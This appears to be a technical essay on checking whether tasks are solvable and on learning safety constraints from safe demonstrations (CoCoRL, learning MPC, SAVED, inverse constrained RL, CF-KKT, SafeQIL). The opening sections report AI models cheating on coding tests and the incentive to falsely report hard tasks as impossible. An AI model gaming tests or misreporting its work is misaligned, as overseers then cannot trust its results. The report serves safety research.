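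In one large group of Anthropic's coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, and earlier models did so in 0.12% to 0.44%. Attempts to cheat were much more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the environments where Anthropic could compare models. Earlier research found that rewarding a model for cheating makes it misaligned in general. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes this and cites tests that found no such effect.

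A developer who knows that a task is impossible can reward the agent for reporting it. This is riskier when nobody knows whether the task is possible. If a report earns 0.3 on every task and a pass earns 1, the agent does best by reporting every task that it has less than a 30% chance of passing, including hard tasks with good solutions.

### A strong model in place of a human witness

If a task has a human reference solution and replaying it fails, the task needs a closer look. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had no such solutions in *X-Coder*, where they trained models for programming contests on problems, solutions and tests all written by AI models. They ran several candidate programs on each test and took the majority answer as the expected output. They then gave each problem to GPT-5 and discarded it if GPT-5's program failed every test, which removed about 36.9% of the problems.

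Here, GPT-5's run takes the place of a human demonstration. In one respect an AI solution is better evidence than a human one, because a solver with the same tools and permissions as the agent leaves less doubt about whether software can do the task. But this filter is lenient, since it keeps any problem where GPT-5 passes at least one test. GPT-5 passed all the tests in a single attempt for 67% of the problems kept. For the other third, that attempt doesn't show that the whole task can be completed.

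The surviving set still contained errors. Wu and colleagues had people check 150 of its problems. The checkers judged 90.0% to be well defined, and found the chosen solution correct for 87.3% and the expected outputs correct for 87.3%. Most of the wrong outputs came from tests whose expected answer was blank, which an added filter now rejects. A problem with a wrong expected output is much like a one-off task in ImpossibleBench, except that it was made impossible by accident.

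Relying on a model's solutions to show that problems are solvable also introduces bias. The filter discards solvable problems that are too hard for GPT-5, and a stronger model may learn the most from those. Humans checked only the problems that passed the filter, so their check can't show how many of the discarded ones were solvable.

The filter may also keep a faulty problem if GPT-5 makes the same mistake as the models that voted on the answers. Wu and colleagues checked the voting for shared mistakes on 500 real contest problems with known answers. Four programs from one model agreed on the right output for 89.9% of tests. With two programs from each of two models, the figure rose to 92.6%. Mixing models reduces shared mistakes, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule them out.

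A solver can also pass by cheating, as GPT-5 did on most of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports an attempt by METR, which evaluates AI models, to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable. An AI run is evidence that a task can be completed safely only if someone has established that the run kept to the rules, which takes the same separate safety check as a human run.

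### Why a missing solution proves little

The absence of a human solution is only as informative as the search for one. Suppose that 10% of a set of tasks are impossible, and that people would have solved and recorded 20% of the possible ones. The probability that a task without a recording is impossible is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%

which is hardly more than before anyone looked. If people had searched so thoroughly that they would have solved and recorded 95% of the possible tasks, the figure would be 69%.

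An agent's failure also doesn't show that a task is impossible, even when the failure is highly predictable. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, call a question unsolvable if a given model doesn't solve it under a fixed setup. Simple classifiers predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether a model would fail, using its internal state before it began to reason. But the questions came from mathematics competitions such as the AIME, so they all have known answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the signal the classifiers detected may partly reflect the questions' difficulty.

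Showing that a task is impossible to complete safely requires an argument about the task itself. Davidovich and colleagues had such an argument for the seven Terminal-Bench tasks whose instructions require something the security policy forbids. Without one, a developer can reasonably keep an unsolved task in a test set, labelled as uncertified. Training on the task is riskier, because if it is impossible to complete safely, every passing run will be a violation.

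### A proof with no human precedent

Even a long, determined search can miss a solution that exists. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

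There was no human solution to compare the proof with, but the check didn't need one, because Lean accepts or rejects each step in the same way whoever wrote it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had already proved that theorem in the 1990s, so it was clear beforehand that a proof existed.

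An AI success can show that a task is possible, but it usually leaves open whether people could also have done it. Mathematicians might eventually have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, so the proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude doesn't show that the problem was beyond people. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

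Lean also certifies only that the conclusion follows from the axioms, so a proof that an agent had computed on stolen machines would still be valid. A theorem states everything its proof has to establish, but an instruction to replace a disk leaves out most of what the owner cares about, such as keeping the customer list private. An agent could formally prove that its repair loses no orders, but the proof would apply to a mathematical model of the server, and a loose cable missing from the model could still cause lost orders. If no technician has ever done the repair, the developer has to get evidence of safety by running the agent on a copy of the server and logging every attempt.

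## Keeping the agent inside demonstrated behaviour

When safe demonstrations do exist, a developer can use them to limit what the agent may do. The agent pursues the developer's goal, but only within behaviour that the demonstrations show to be safe. This takes one premise about the demonstrators, which is that they broke no constraint. They may have been slow or clumsy, or had goals that the developer doesn't know. (Methods that also assume the demonstrators did as well as anyone could infer more, but the assumption is much stronger.)

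Some of these methods limit the agent's average behaviour over many runs. Others let it depart from the demonstrations for a few steps if it can return to a state from which a demonstrator has finished the task.

### Averages of safe policies

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), starts from several safe policies that served different goals under the same constraints. For example, some drivers turn left at a junction and others turn right, but they all keep their distance and avoid crashes. The developer does not know the drivers' rewards or the exact constraints.

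The developer does have to choose features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a single step, such as whether the car is speeding. CoCoRL summarises each policy by its expected discounted features:

f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The main assumption is that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features, c(s, a) = φ · f(s, a), for some weights φ that nobody needs to know. If there are finitely many states and actions, the developer can ensure this holds by using the occupancy measure itself as the list of features.

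Now take any policy π whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones, with weights λᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. If every demonstrated policy πᵢ keeps its expected cost within the limit d, then so does π:

f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ f(πᵢ)

C(π) = φ · f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ C(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ d = d

The same two-line argument applies to each constraint separately. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrated points. With two features, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

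Suppose the two features are speeding and following too closely, both scaled from 0 to 1. One safe driver averages (0.2, 0.6) and another (0.6, 0.2). A policy at (0.4, 0.4) is halfway between them, so it is safe too. A policy at (0.6, 0.6) might be unsafe, even though neither number exceeds the highest a safe driver averaged. For example, the true rule could cap the sum of the two numbers at 0.8. Both drivers and the halfway policy have a sum of exactly 0.8, while the last policy has a sum of 1.2.

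Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. Each flat side of the hull corresponds to a linear limit on the features. Every demonstration satisfies these limits, so they could be the true constraints, and any policy outside the hull breaks at least one of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the result a "worst-case (pessimistic)" constraint.

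CoCoRL doesn't certify a driver at (0.1, 0.1), even though she speeds less and keeps a greater distance than either demonstrator. It works without information that these features are harmful, and for a feature such as checking the mirrors, a lower value would be worse. A developer who knows that increasing a feature never lowers a cost can also certify every policy that is at least as low as some certified policy on all features. Without that knowledge, two demonstrations certify only the points on the line between them, and with ten features it takes at least eleven demonstrations to enclose any volume. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses the range of behaviour that the demonstrations cover to adjust the agent's value estimates directly, without identifying constraints.

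Averaging demonstrators' actions can be unsafe even when averaging their policies is safe. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right. The agent can safely average their policies by choosing one driver at random before it sets off and following that driver all the way. But if it averages their steering, it drives into the obstacle. The same problem affects planners that try out many random action sequences and then blend the best ones. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves out the blending step because a weighted average of safe sequences is not necessarily safe.

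CoCoRL also certifies policies that are not mixtures of the demonstrated ones, as long as their features fall inside the hull. This lets the agent find a new way to do a new task, but the guarantee covers only what the features measure. An agent with the right averages for speeding and distance could run every red light if no feature records red lights.

According to Lindner and colleagues, the method's two main limitations are that it needs good features and that the demonstrations must really be safe. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same geometric picture to language models and takes the features from the model's internal representations. That approach relies on evidence that high-level concepts correspond to directions in those representations, so the limits could fail to cover a harmful concept that has no such direction.

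### Rare disasters within an average limit

CoCoRL limits expected costs, so it can allow rare catastrophes. Suppose the technician loses one order in every ten repairs, and the employer accepts that. An agent that loses 1,000 orders in one repair out of every 10,000 has the same average, 0.1 orders per repair. If lost orders are the only feature, the two are equally safe by CoCoRL's standard.

The problem disappears if every demonstrated policy has an expected loss of exactly zero. A certified policy's expected loss is then an average of zeros, which is zero, and since the number of lost orders can't be negative, the policy never loses one. But no number of recordings without lost orders can establish that the expected loss is exactly zero. A developer can add a feature for large losses, such as "more than ten orders lost", which limits how often they happen but doesn't rule them out.

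Such limits can be loose. In Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment, a policy counted as safe even if the car was speeding in up to 20% of steps, following too closely in up to 20%, off the road in up to 10% and in a collision in up to 5%.

### Gridworld and driving tests

The first experiments used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells, and four constraints limited how often the agent could visit 10 cells. Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, and with an idealised imitator that stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new reward. They ran each comparison on 100 random grids.

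| Test in the grid | CoCoRL | Inferred rewards | Idealised imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grid, same kind of goals | Safe | Unsafe | Safe, same result as CoCoRL |
| Same grid, new goals | Safe | Unsafe | Safe, same result as CoCoRL |
| Random slips in 20% of moves during the demonstrations, none afterwards | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The last row follows from the two-line proof. Once the slips stop, a stored policy visits different cells and may break a limit even if it was safe before. CoCoRL calculates a policy's features in the new grid and requires them to fall inside the old hull. The proof doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so it still holds as long as the costs and limits stay the same.

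A simple example shows why inferred rewards fail. Suppose there are two actions and the constraints allow each at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. A reward function that makes this policy optimal must assign both actions the same value, so always taking the first action is also optimal, even though it breaks a limit.

The driving test used a simulated junction with other cars. CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of left and right turns, and then it had to drive straight on. In a separate test, it learned from demonstrations in cautious traffic and then drove in aggressive traffic. Every policy that the optimiser found inside the hull was safe by the limits above, and CoCoRL scored well with about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, so the car stood still before the junction, which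 is safe but gets no reward. The policies from inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but broke the rules that conflicted with driving fast, such as speed limits and safe distances.

These results are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for the idea that human driving provides good limits. A computer generated the demonstrations by optimising under the true constraints, which guaranteed that they were safe. Lindner and colleagues also gave the method only the four features that record bad events, so they supplied much of the information it would otherwise have had to learn from more varied drivers.

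### How many recordings it takes

So far, the guarantee assumes that the developer knows each policy's expected features exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate them from recordings. Suppose there are k demonstrated policies, q constraints and m features, and the developer accepts a probability δ that the estimates are too far off. Lindner and colleagues' theorem says that no cost will exceed its limit by more than ε if the number of recorded runs of each policy is

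N > m ln(qk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

The formula is not quite right as printed. Its proof uses a standard inequality in which the range of the total cost should be squared, and the square is missing. The total discounted cost of a run can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), because each step costs at most 1, so the same argument done correctly gives

N > ln(qk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

With 200 policies, four constraints, four features, γ = 0.9, δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, the printed formula gives about 19,400 runs of each policy, and the corrected one gives about 48,400. The printed number is large enough whenever there are at least 1/(1 − γ) features (ten here). Halving ε quadruples the number of runs required.

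No employer will record 48,400 repairs by each technician, but the bound is cautious, so fewer runs may be enough. For small samples, Lindner and colleagues suggest a more careful construction that puts a margin of error around each estimate and certifies only the points that would be inside the hull for any true values within those margins. If the margins are wide, there may be no such points.

### Ending every plan where someone has finished

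A single run can be much more useful if the developer limits states instead of averages. Many robots and vehicles use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller uses a model of the system to plan the next N steps, carries out the first one and then plans again. A plan that looks safe for N steps can still lead to a state with no safe way out. For example, a racing car that plans only a short distance ahead may speed up towards a bend that lies beyond the end of its plan.

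Engineers keep a system safe beyond the end of each plan by requiring the plan to end in a set of states where the system can remain safe indefinitely. For most robots, nobody knows how to calculate a large set of this kind exactly. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, build one from the states visited in successful runs and call it the sampled safe set. If a car reached the finish without breaking a constraint, the rest of its run was a safe way to finish from each state it passed through.

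Suppose that every new run begins in the same state as the recorded one, that the model is exact and that each plan must end in the sampled safe set. Then the controller always has a safe plan:

1. At the start, it can copy the first N actions of the recorded run. These break no constraint and end in a recorded state.
2. Suppose that at some moment it has a plan ending in a recorded state x. It carries out the first action, and because the model is exact, the system arrives where the plan predicted.
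3. The other N − 1 actions of the plan still lead to x. The controller can add the action that the recorded run took at x, which leads to the next recorded state. It again has an N-step plan that ends in the safe set.
4. It can repeat steps 2 and 3 until the task is finished.

Engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The controller uses the fallback plan only if no other available plan scores better on its objective. The plan it chooses may pass through states that no run has visited, and each new successful run adds its states to the set.

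The method also guarantees that no run has a higher cost than the one before it. Each recorded state is stored with the lowest cost at which any earlier run finished from there, and the controller adds this to the cost of its plan. At the start, the controller could repeat the previous run at the same cost, so its best plan costs no more than that run. At every later step, the fallback plan keeps the total from rising.

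In one of Rosolia and Borrelli's simulations, a car with limited acceleration had to get round an obstacle and stop at a fixed point. A crude first run took 39 steps. The next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16, after which the time stopped improving, and a conventional solver that started from this path found nothing better nearby. However, if the first run passes the obstacle on the left, the controller can switch to a route on the right only if it can rejoin a recorded state within N steps. The demonstration could therefore keep the agent on the left indefinitely, even if the right is faster.

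For the disk repair, a developer could let the agent depart from the technician's commands only if it can return within, say, five commands to a state from which she completed the repair. The agent could then skip her pauses and reorder harmless steps. But the state description must include everything that affects whether the repair can still be finished. If it records that a snapshot exists but not whether it is readable, "disk out, snapshot exists" counts as a safe state even when the snapshot is unreadable and the repair will fail.

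### Noise and learned models in SAVED

With noise, the argument fails at its second step because the system doesn't arrive exactly where the plan predicted, so the remaining actions may no longer lead to x. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) points out that the standard argument therefore doesn't apply to uncertain systems. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) fixes this for linear systems by building the safe set from every state that the earlier controller could have reached under any of the disturbances, instead of from the one path it took.

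Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, go further and apply the idea to robots whose behaviour is noisy, nonlinear and unknown at the outset. They need a fixed goal, a nearly fixed starting state, a program that checks whether a state breaks a constraint, and some demonstrations that are safe but may be slow. SAVED then works as follows:

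1. Train five neural networks on the demonstrations to predict the next state. Where their predictions differ, the model is uncertain.
2. Treat every state within a distance α of a state on a successful run as part of the safe set.
3. At each moment, try out many action sequences in simulation, several times each.
4. Discard a sequence if any of its simulations ends outside the safe set, or if more than a share 1 − β of them break a constraint.
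5. Carry out the first action of the best remaining sequence.
6. After a successful run, add its states to the safe set. Remove very old ones, since the current policy may have forgotten how to finish from there.

SAVED never violated a constraint in four simulated navigation tasks with 50 or 100 demonstrations each. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed only the safe set, the robot completed the tasks much less often, especially where there were obstacles.

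A da Vinci surgical robot also used SAVED to learn to tie a knot faster. A hand-written program provided 100 demonstrations, which took about 34 steps on average, and the learned movements had to stay within a centimetre of them. During the first 50 training runs, which took about an hour, SAVED succeeded more than 75% of the time and the comparison methods less than 5%. After training with SAVED, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking about 22 steps on average.

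Twenty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The robot also broke constraints occasionally during training. A β of 0.8 permitted this, because the robot could follow a plan even if a fifth of its simulations broke a constraint.

SAVED also lacks the guarantee because its simulations come from a learned model that may be wrong, and because a state within α of a safe one may itself be unsafe, such as the one just before the snapshot finishes. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

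### Recent controllers and the gap in the proof

*Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) applied the sampled safe set to racing drones. The controller starts from one successful but slow flight through the gates. It cut lap times by up to 60.85%, and on a real drone it beat even the most aggressively tuned version of a leading controller by 6.05%.

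Checking a plan against thousands of separate recorded states is too slow, so the controller uses a modified safe set. It picks the recorded states nearest to where the plan will end and allows the plan to end at any weighted average of them. *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) uses a similar method for a car that learns to drive at the limit of its grip, averaging 16 states from each of the last two laps that passed its checks.

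*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) shows when such averages are safe. In a linear system, averaging the actions of two runs also averages their states, so if the constraints are convex (any point between two allowed points is allowed), the averaged run is safe. Drones and cars are not linear, and obstacles make the constraints non-convex. For example, the point halfway between a path on the left of a pillar and a path on the right may be inside the pillar. Averaging only neighbouring states makes such errors less likely, but the proof still doesn't apply. An average of 32 recorded states may have no way to the finish, even though a demonstration reached the finish from each of them.

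In *SIT-LMPC*, Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026), including Rosolia, extend the method to general noisy nonlinear systems and suggest safe human demonstrations as one source of the first safe set. As formulated, their constraints are stricter than CoCoRL's because they must hold with probability 1 instead of on average. The working controller instead penalises violations. It tries many penalty weights at once and, among the plans whose predicted path obeys the constraints, picks the one with the lowest objective value. If no plan obeys them, it picks the one with the smallest predicted violation. The constraints are therefore no longer hard limits, though this may be the best available choice for a vehicle already in motion.

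*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) separates learning from safety. The agent can propose any action, and a filter changes it as little as possible while keeping a safe plan available. The filter needs an initial controller that already keeps the system safe, and the safe set grows as data comes in.

According to Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, all guarantees disappear unless, from every state in the safe set, the system can take a step that stays in the set. Leaving safe states out of the set can break this condition. For example, if the developer stores only every second state of a safe run to save memory, the next step from each stored state may lead to a state that is missing from the set. The third step of Rosolia and Borrelli's argument then fails, even though every stored state is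 safe.

Lunardi and colleagues get their safe sets from numerical approximation instead of demonstrations, but their solution would also help with the thinned-out recording. They define broader kinds of safe set, which the system may leave for a limited number of steps as long as it can return, and they apply the constraint at other points of the plan as well as the end. If the controller can't find a new plan, a safe-abort procedure can still keep the robot safe, provided the approximate set lies entirely inside a suitable exact one. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm, their controllers broke fewer constraints than earlier methods. The mathematics is easy to get wrong, and the paper corrects a mistake in the theory behind the team's 2024 controller.

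## Inferring what is forbidden from what experts avoided

A safe demonstration shows only what is allowed. Behaviour that no demonstrator showed could be forbidden or merely untried, which is why a convex safe set leaves all of it out. A developer can learn something about what is forbidden by also assuming that the expert wanted to minimise a quantity such as route length or repair time, and was good at doing so. If she could have taken a shorter route and didn't, that route probably breaks a rule.

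Suppose a woman crosses an unmarked field between two gates 10 metres apart. She walks 6 metres to a point on the left, then turns and walks another 6 metres to the far gate. If she wanted the shortest permitted route, every route under 12 metres must touch forbidden ground. All these routes lie inside an ellipse 12 metres long and about 6.6 metres wide, so the forbidden ground must cut across that ellipse between the gates. Her walk doesn't show the shape of the forbidden ground, because a thin fence and a diamond-shaped pond would cause the same detour. The straight route contains at least one forbidden point, but her walk doesn't show where it is.

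The inference fails if she didn't know about the shorter routes, couldn't take them or cared about something besides distance.

### Sampling cheaper routes

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They assume that the developer knows what the expert was minimising, how the system responds to each action, which actions are physically possible, and where each task starts and ends. The forbidden region is unknown but the same for every task. The algorithm works as follows:

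1. Change a demonstration at random, many times over. Keep a changed version only if it costs less than the original, still reaches the goal and respects the known limits.
2. Label every version kept as unsafe.
3. Divide the space into cells, and let O(z) be 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it isn't.
4. Search for values of O that fit all the data. This is an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions:

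Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory

5. To find the cells that are certainly forbidden, set each cell to 0 in turn and search again. If no solution exists, every map that fits the data has that cell forbidden.

A long trajectory provides little information. If it passes through ten unfamiliar cells, it rules out only the maps in which all ten are allowed, or one map in 1,024. A trajectory that differs from a demonstration in a single cell rules out half the maps, because that cell must be the forbidden one. The algorithm therefore varies short stretches of a demonstration and keeps the rest fixed.

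In one example, the forbidden region is a U shape on a 5-by-5 grid, which allows about 33.6 million possible maps. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the more efficient paths that the experts avoided reduces them to three. These three maps differ only in two cells, at least one of which must be forbidden. No task has a more efficient path that passes through just one of the two, so further demonstrations can't show which map is correct.

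Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit. Demonstrations can show that a point is forbidden only if every other point on some path better than the expert's is known to be safe, including the points just before and after it. The forbidden point is therefore within one step of safe ground. If no step is longer than Δx, demonstrations can prove that points are forbidden only in an outer shell of the region, at most Δx thick. For someone who walks in half-metre steps, that is the outer half-metre of the pond. An agent that also walks doesn't need to know about the middle, since it would have to cross the shell to get there, but an agent that can jump might land in the middle. Demonstrations can also fail to reveal parts of the shell. Along a long straight bank, for instance, no shorter route enters the pond for only a single step.

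Describing the problem well makes it much easier to infer what is forbidden. In a simulation of a robot on hilly ground, each cell was a range of steepness instead of a place, and one safe path was enough to recover the exact slope at which the robot would slip. But the developer had to know beforehand that slope was what mattered.

The inference weakens quickly if the expert is careless. If an expert's cost c can be up to 1 + δ times the lowest possible, we can conclude only that routes costing less than c/(1 + δ) are forbidden. If the woman's walks can be up to 10% longer than necessary, her 12-metre walk shows only that routes under 10.9 metres are forbidden. At 20%, the threshold falls to 10 metres. No route between the gates is shorter than that, so her detour doesn't prove that any route is forbidden.

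Chou and colleagues used probabilities to allow for imperfect driving when people steered a simulated car. They treated a route as certainly unsafe if its cost was less than 90% of that of the driver's route, and lowered the probability steadily to zero as the cost approached the driver's. The resulting map had the largest error in their experiments.

The expert's equipment matters too, because the algorithm relies on the developer's model of which actions were physically possible. If the woman was pushing a wheelbarrow that sinks in soft ground and the developer models her as an ordinary walker, the algorithm will mark the soft ground as forbidden. Similarly, it will mark diagonal movements of a robot arm as forbidden if the operator's joystick couldn't make them and the developer's model assumes it could. These mistakes usually make an agent too cautious, but they can also rule out its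 only safe route.

### Why an inferred reward can be unsafe

A developer could try to infer a reward function instead of constraints, explaining the detour by a low reward for walking on certain ground. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems, including the earlier coin-toss example, this can produce an unsafe policy whichever algorithm infers the reward. The proof relies on the fact that every optimal policy in some constrained problems has to choose at random, while without constraints there is always an optimal policy that never randomises. An agent that maximises the inferred reward can therefore settle on a fixed choice that breaks a limit.

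The developer also can't always express a rule as one penalty for several tasks, even if the reward for each task is known. Suppose drivers may use a bus lane on at most half their trips, and the lane saves one minute on one route and two on another. Expert drivers use it on exactly half their trips on both routes. A penalty explains this only if it exactly cancels the time saved, so it would have to be one minute on the first route and two on the second. An agent that learns the one-minute penalty on the first route will use the bus lane on every trip on the second. In the driving experiments by Lindner and colleagues, policies based on inferred rewards broke the limits far more often when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

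A large enough penalty would be sufficient to enforce an outright ban. The proof applies to rules that allow something up to a limit, and for those the developer needs to learn the limit itself.

### A loop between learner and constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for a constraint that would make a reward-seeking learner behave like the expert. The developer supplies the reward function and usually a simulator, and training alternates between two steps:

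π ← the policy with the highest J(π) among those with C(π) ≤ κ

c ← the cost function that makes C(π) − C(expert) as large as possible

Here J is expected reward, C is expected cost under the current cost function c, and κ is a small tolerance. In the field, the learner starts with no constraint and walks straight across. The expert never walked there, so the second step assigns a high cost to the middle of the field. The learner then swerves a metre to the left, and the second step assigns a high cost to that strip too. The loop ends when the learner's best permitted route is the expert's 12-metre detour.

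Neural networks can represent both the policy and the cost, so the developer doesn't need a grid of cells or an explicit formula for how the system moves. But the second step only detects differences between the learner and the expert, and some differences are harmless. Suppose the technician always restarts a monitoring program before a repair out of habit. A learner that skips the restart saves a minute, and the loop can classify skipping it as forbidden.

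*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar error on a 6-by-6 grid. One group of experts likes walking on grass, another likes rocks, and neither may enter water. The algorithm sorts 20 unlabelled runs by preference, then marks an unvisited tile as forbidden if forbidding it makes the whole set of runs sufficiently more likely. It marked the water, but also harmless tiles that neither group had any reason to visit.

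A threshold sets how much more likely counts as "sufficiently" more likely. If it is too low, the algorithm marks tiles the experts merely disliked as forbidden, and if it is too high, the algorithm misses forbidden tiles. In 50 repetitions of a similar test, an average of 87% of the marked tiles were forbidden, and the algorithm found 96% of the forbidden ones. When Shah and colleagues made it explain all the runs with a single preference, the figures were 86% and 94%, so on this small grid, assuming the wrong number of goals reduced accuracy only slightly.

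### Imagined behaviour in CF-KKT

A learner in such a loop discovers forbidden behaviour partly by trying it, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Offline versions use recordings instead, but they need some from policies that may have broken the rules. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, proposed a method called CF-KKT that learns the constraint from safe expert runs alone. KKT refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. Roughly, any small change that would raise the reward must run into a constraint. The method works in five steps:

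1. Train a neural network on the expert's runs to predict the next state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a run, disturb the actions at random and let the network predict what would have happened. Repeat this 64 times for each stretch.
3. Score each imagined stretch by its reward plus an estimate of the reward still available afterwards.
4. If it scores higher than the expert's own actions do in the same model, train a second network to classify it as forbidden.
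5. Train the second network on the expert's runs as well, so that it allows them and approximately satisfies the KKT conditions there.

The fourth step relies on a short proof. Suppose an imagined stretch scored higher than the expert's and broke no rule. The expert could have followed it and then continued in the best permitted way, for a higher total reward. But the expert's run was already the best permitted one, so the imagined stretch must break a rule. The proof requires a perfect expert, an exact model and an exact estimate of later rewards, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect any of these in practice.

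They therefore checked the premise on five tasks with simulated walking and running robots. Between 92% and 100% of the better-scoring stretches contained a real violation, but in some tasks violations were common anyway. For a two-legged walker with a speed limit, 97% of the states in these stretches broke the limit, but so did about 74% of the states in a comparison set of mediocre runs. The length of the stretches also mattered. In a task where a robot had to stay out of a certain area, none of the chosen stretches broke the rule at the first step, but 83% had by the last.

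In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT's map of the forbidden area overlapped the true one by 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main offline alternative, scored 0.425 even though it also received recordings that could include violations. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its steps in forbidden areas when it used CF-KKT's maps, compared with 14% to 21% when it used ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its steps in forbidden areas because it cut corners.

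On the five robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE. In the best case, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand, but the walker still exceeded its speed limit in 74 steps per thousand. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint from purely safe data, but they used mediocre runs that could contain violations to train the final policies in these tasks.

The method needed both sources of information. With only the imagined stretches, the network rejected every transition in the comparison data on all five tasks, and the robots achieved almost nothing. It allowed too much on four of the five tasks when it had only the KKT conditions. For an ant-like robot with a speed limit, the true rule allowed 77% of the comparison data, the KKT conditions alone allowed 99%, and the full method allowed 68%.

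The developer also has to know what the expert wanted. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward function with a network trained to predict its values, violations in another ant task rose from 15 to 89 steps per thousand. A network that predicts rewards well can still mispredict which small changes would raise them, and the method depends on those predictions. Also training the network to match the true reward's slopes reduced violations to 67, but a developer can't do that without knowing the expert's reward.

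### Caution against reward in SafeQIL

SafeQIL, from *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (February 2026), tries to avoid both recklessness and paralysis. Some constraint-learning methods reject a whole run because of one unfamiliar step, which gives an agent no credit for returning to safety. SafeQIL judges each state separately. A classifier estimates the probability φ that a state is like the demonstrated ones, and the agent's reward is in effect a mixture:

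R = φ · (task reward) + (1 − φ) · ln φ

If the task reward is 1, a state with φ = 0.9 is worth about 0.89 and one with φ = 0.1 about −1.97. The agent can pass through unfamiliar states, but the method penalizes every step there. It also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated one.

The tests used four simulated tasks, each with 40 demonstrations that people recorded with a keyboard. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the safety cost. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no constraint, and VICRL is a version of the loop described above that estimates a probability distribution over constraints.

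| Task | People | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Press the right button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, but it earned much less reward and barely did the last two tasks at all. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL in the circling task and earned about the same reward, but it performed even worse in the button and object tasks.

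People had completed all four tasks at zero cost while controlling the same simulated robots. A safe and adequate solution therefore existed for each task, but the training didn't find it. It is also unclear how much each part of SafeQIL contributes. Without the limit on the value of unfamiliar states, the average cost in the first task was slightly lower, at 29, but it varied much more between the three training runs. The agent also learns by acting, so it needs somewhere to practise where violations do no harm.

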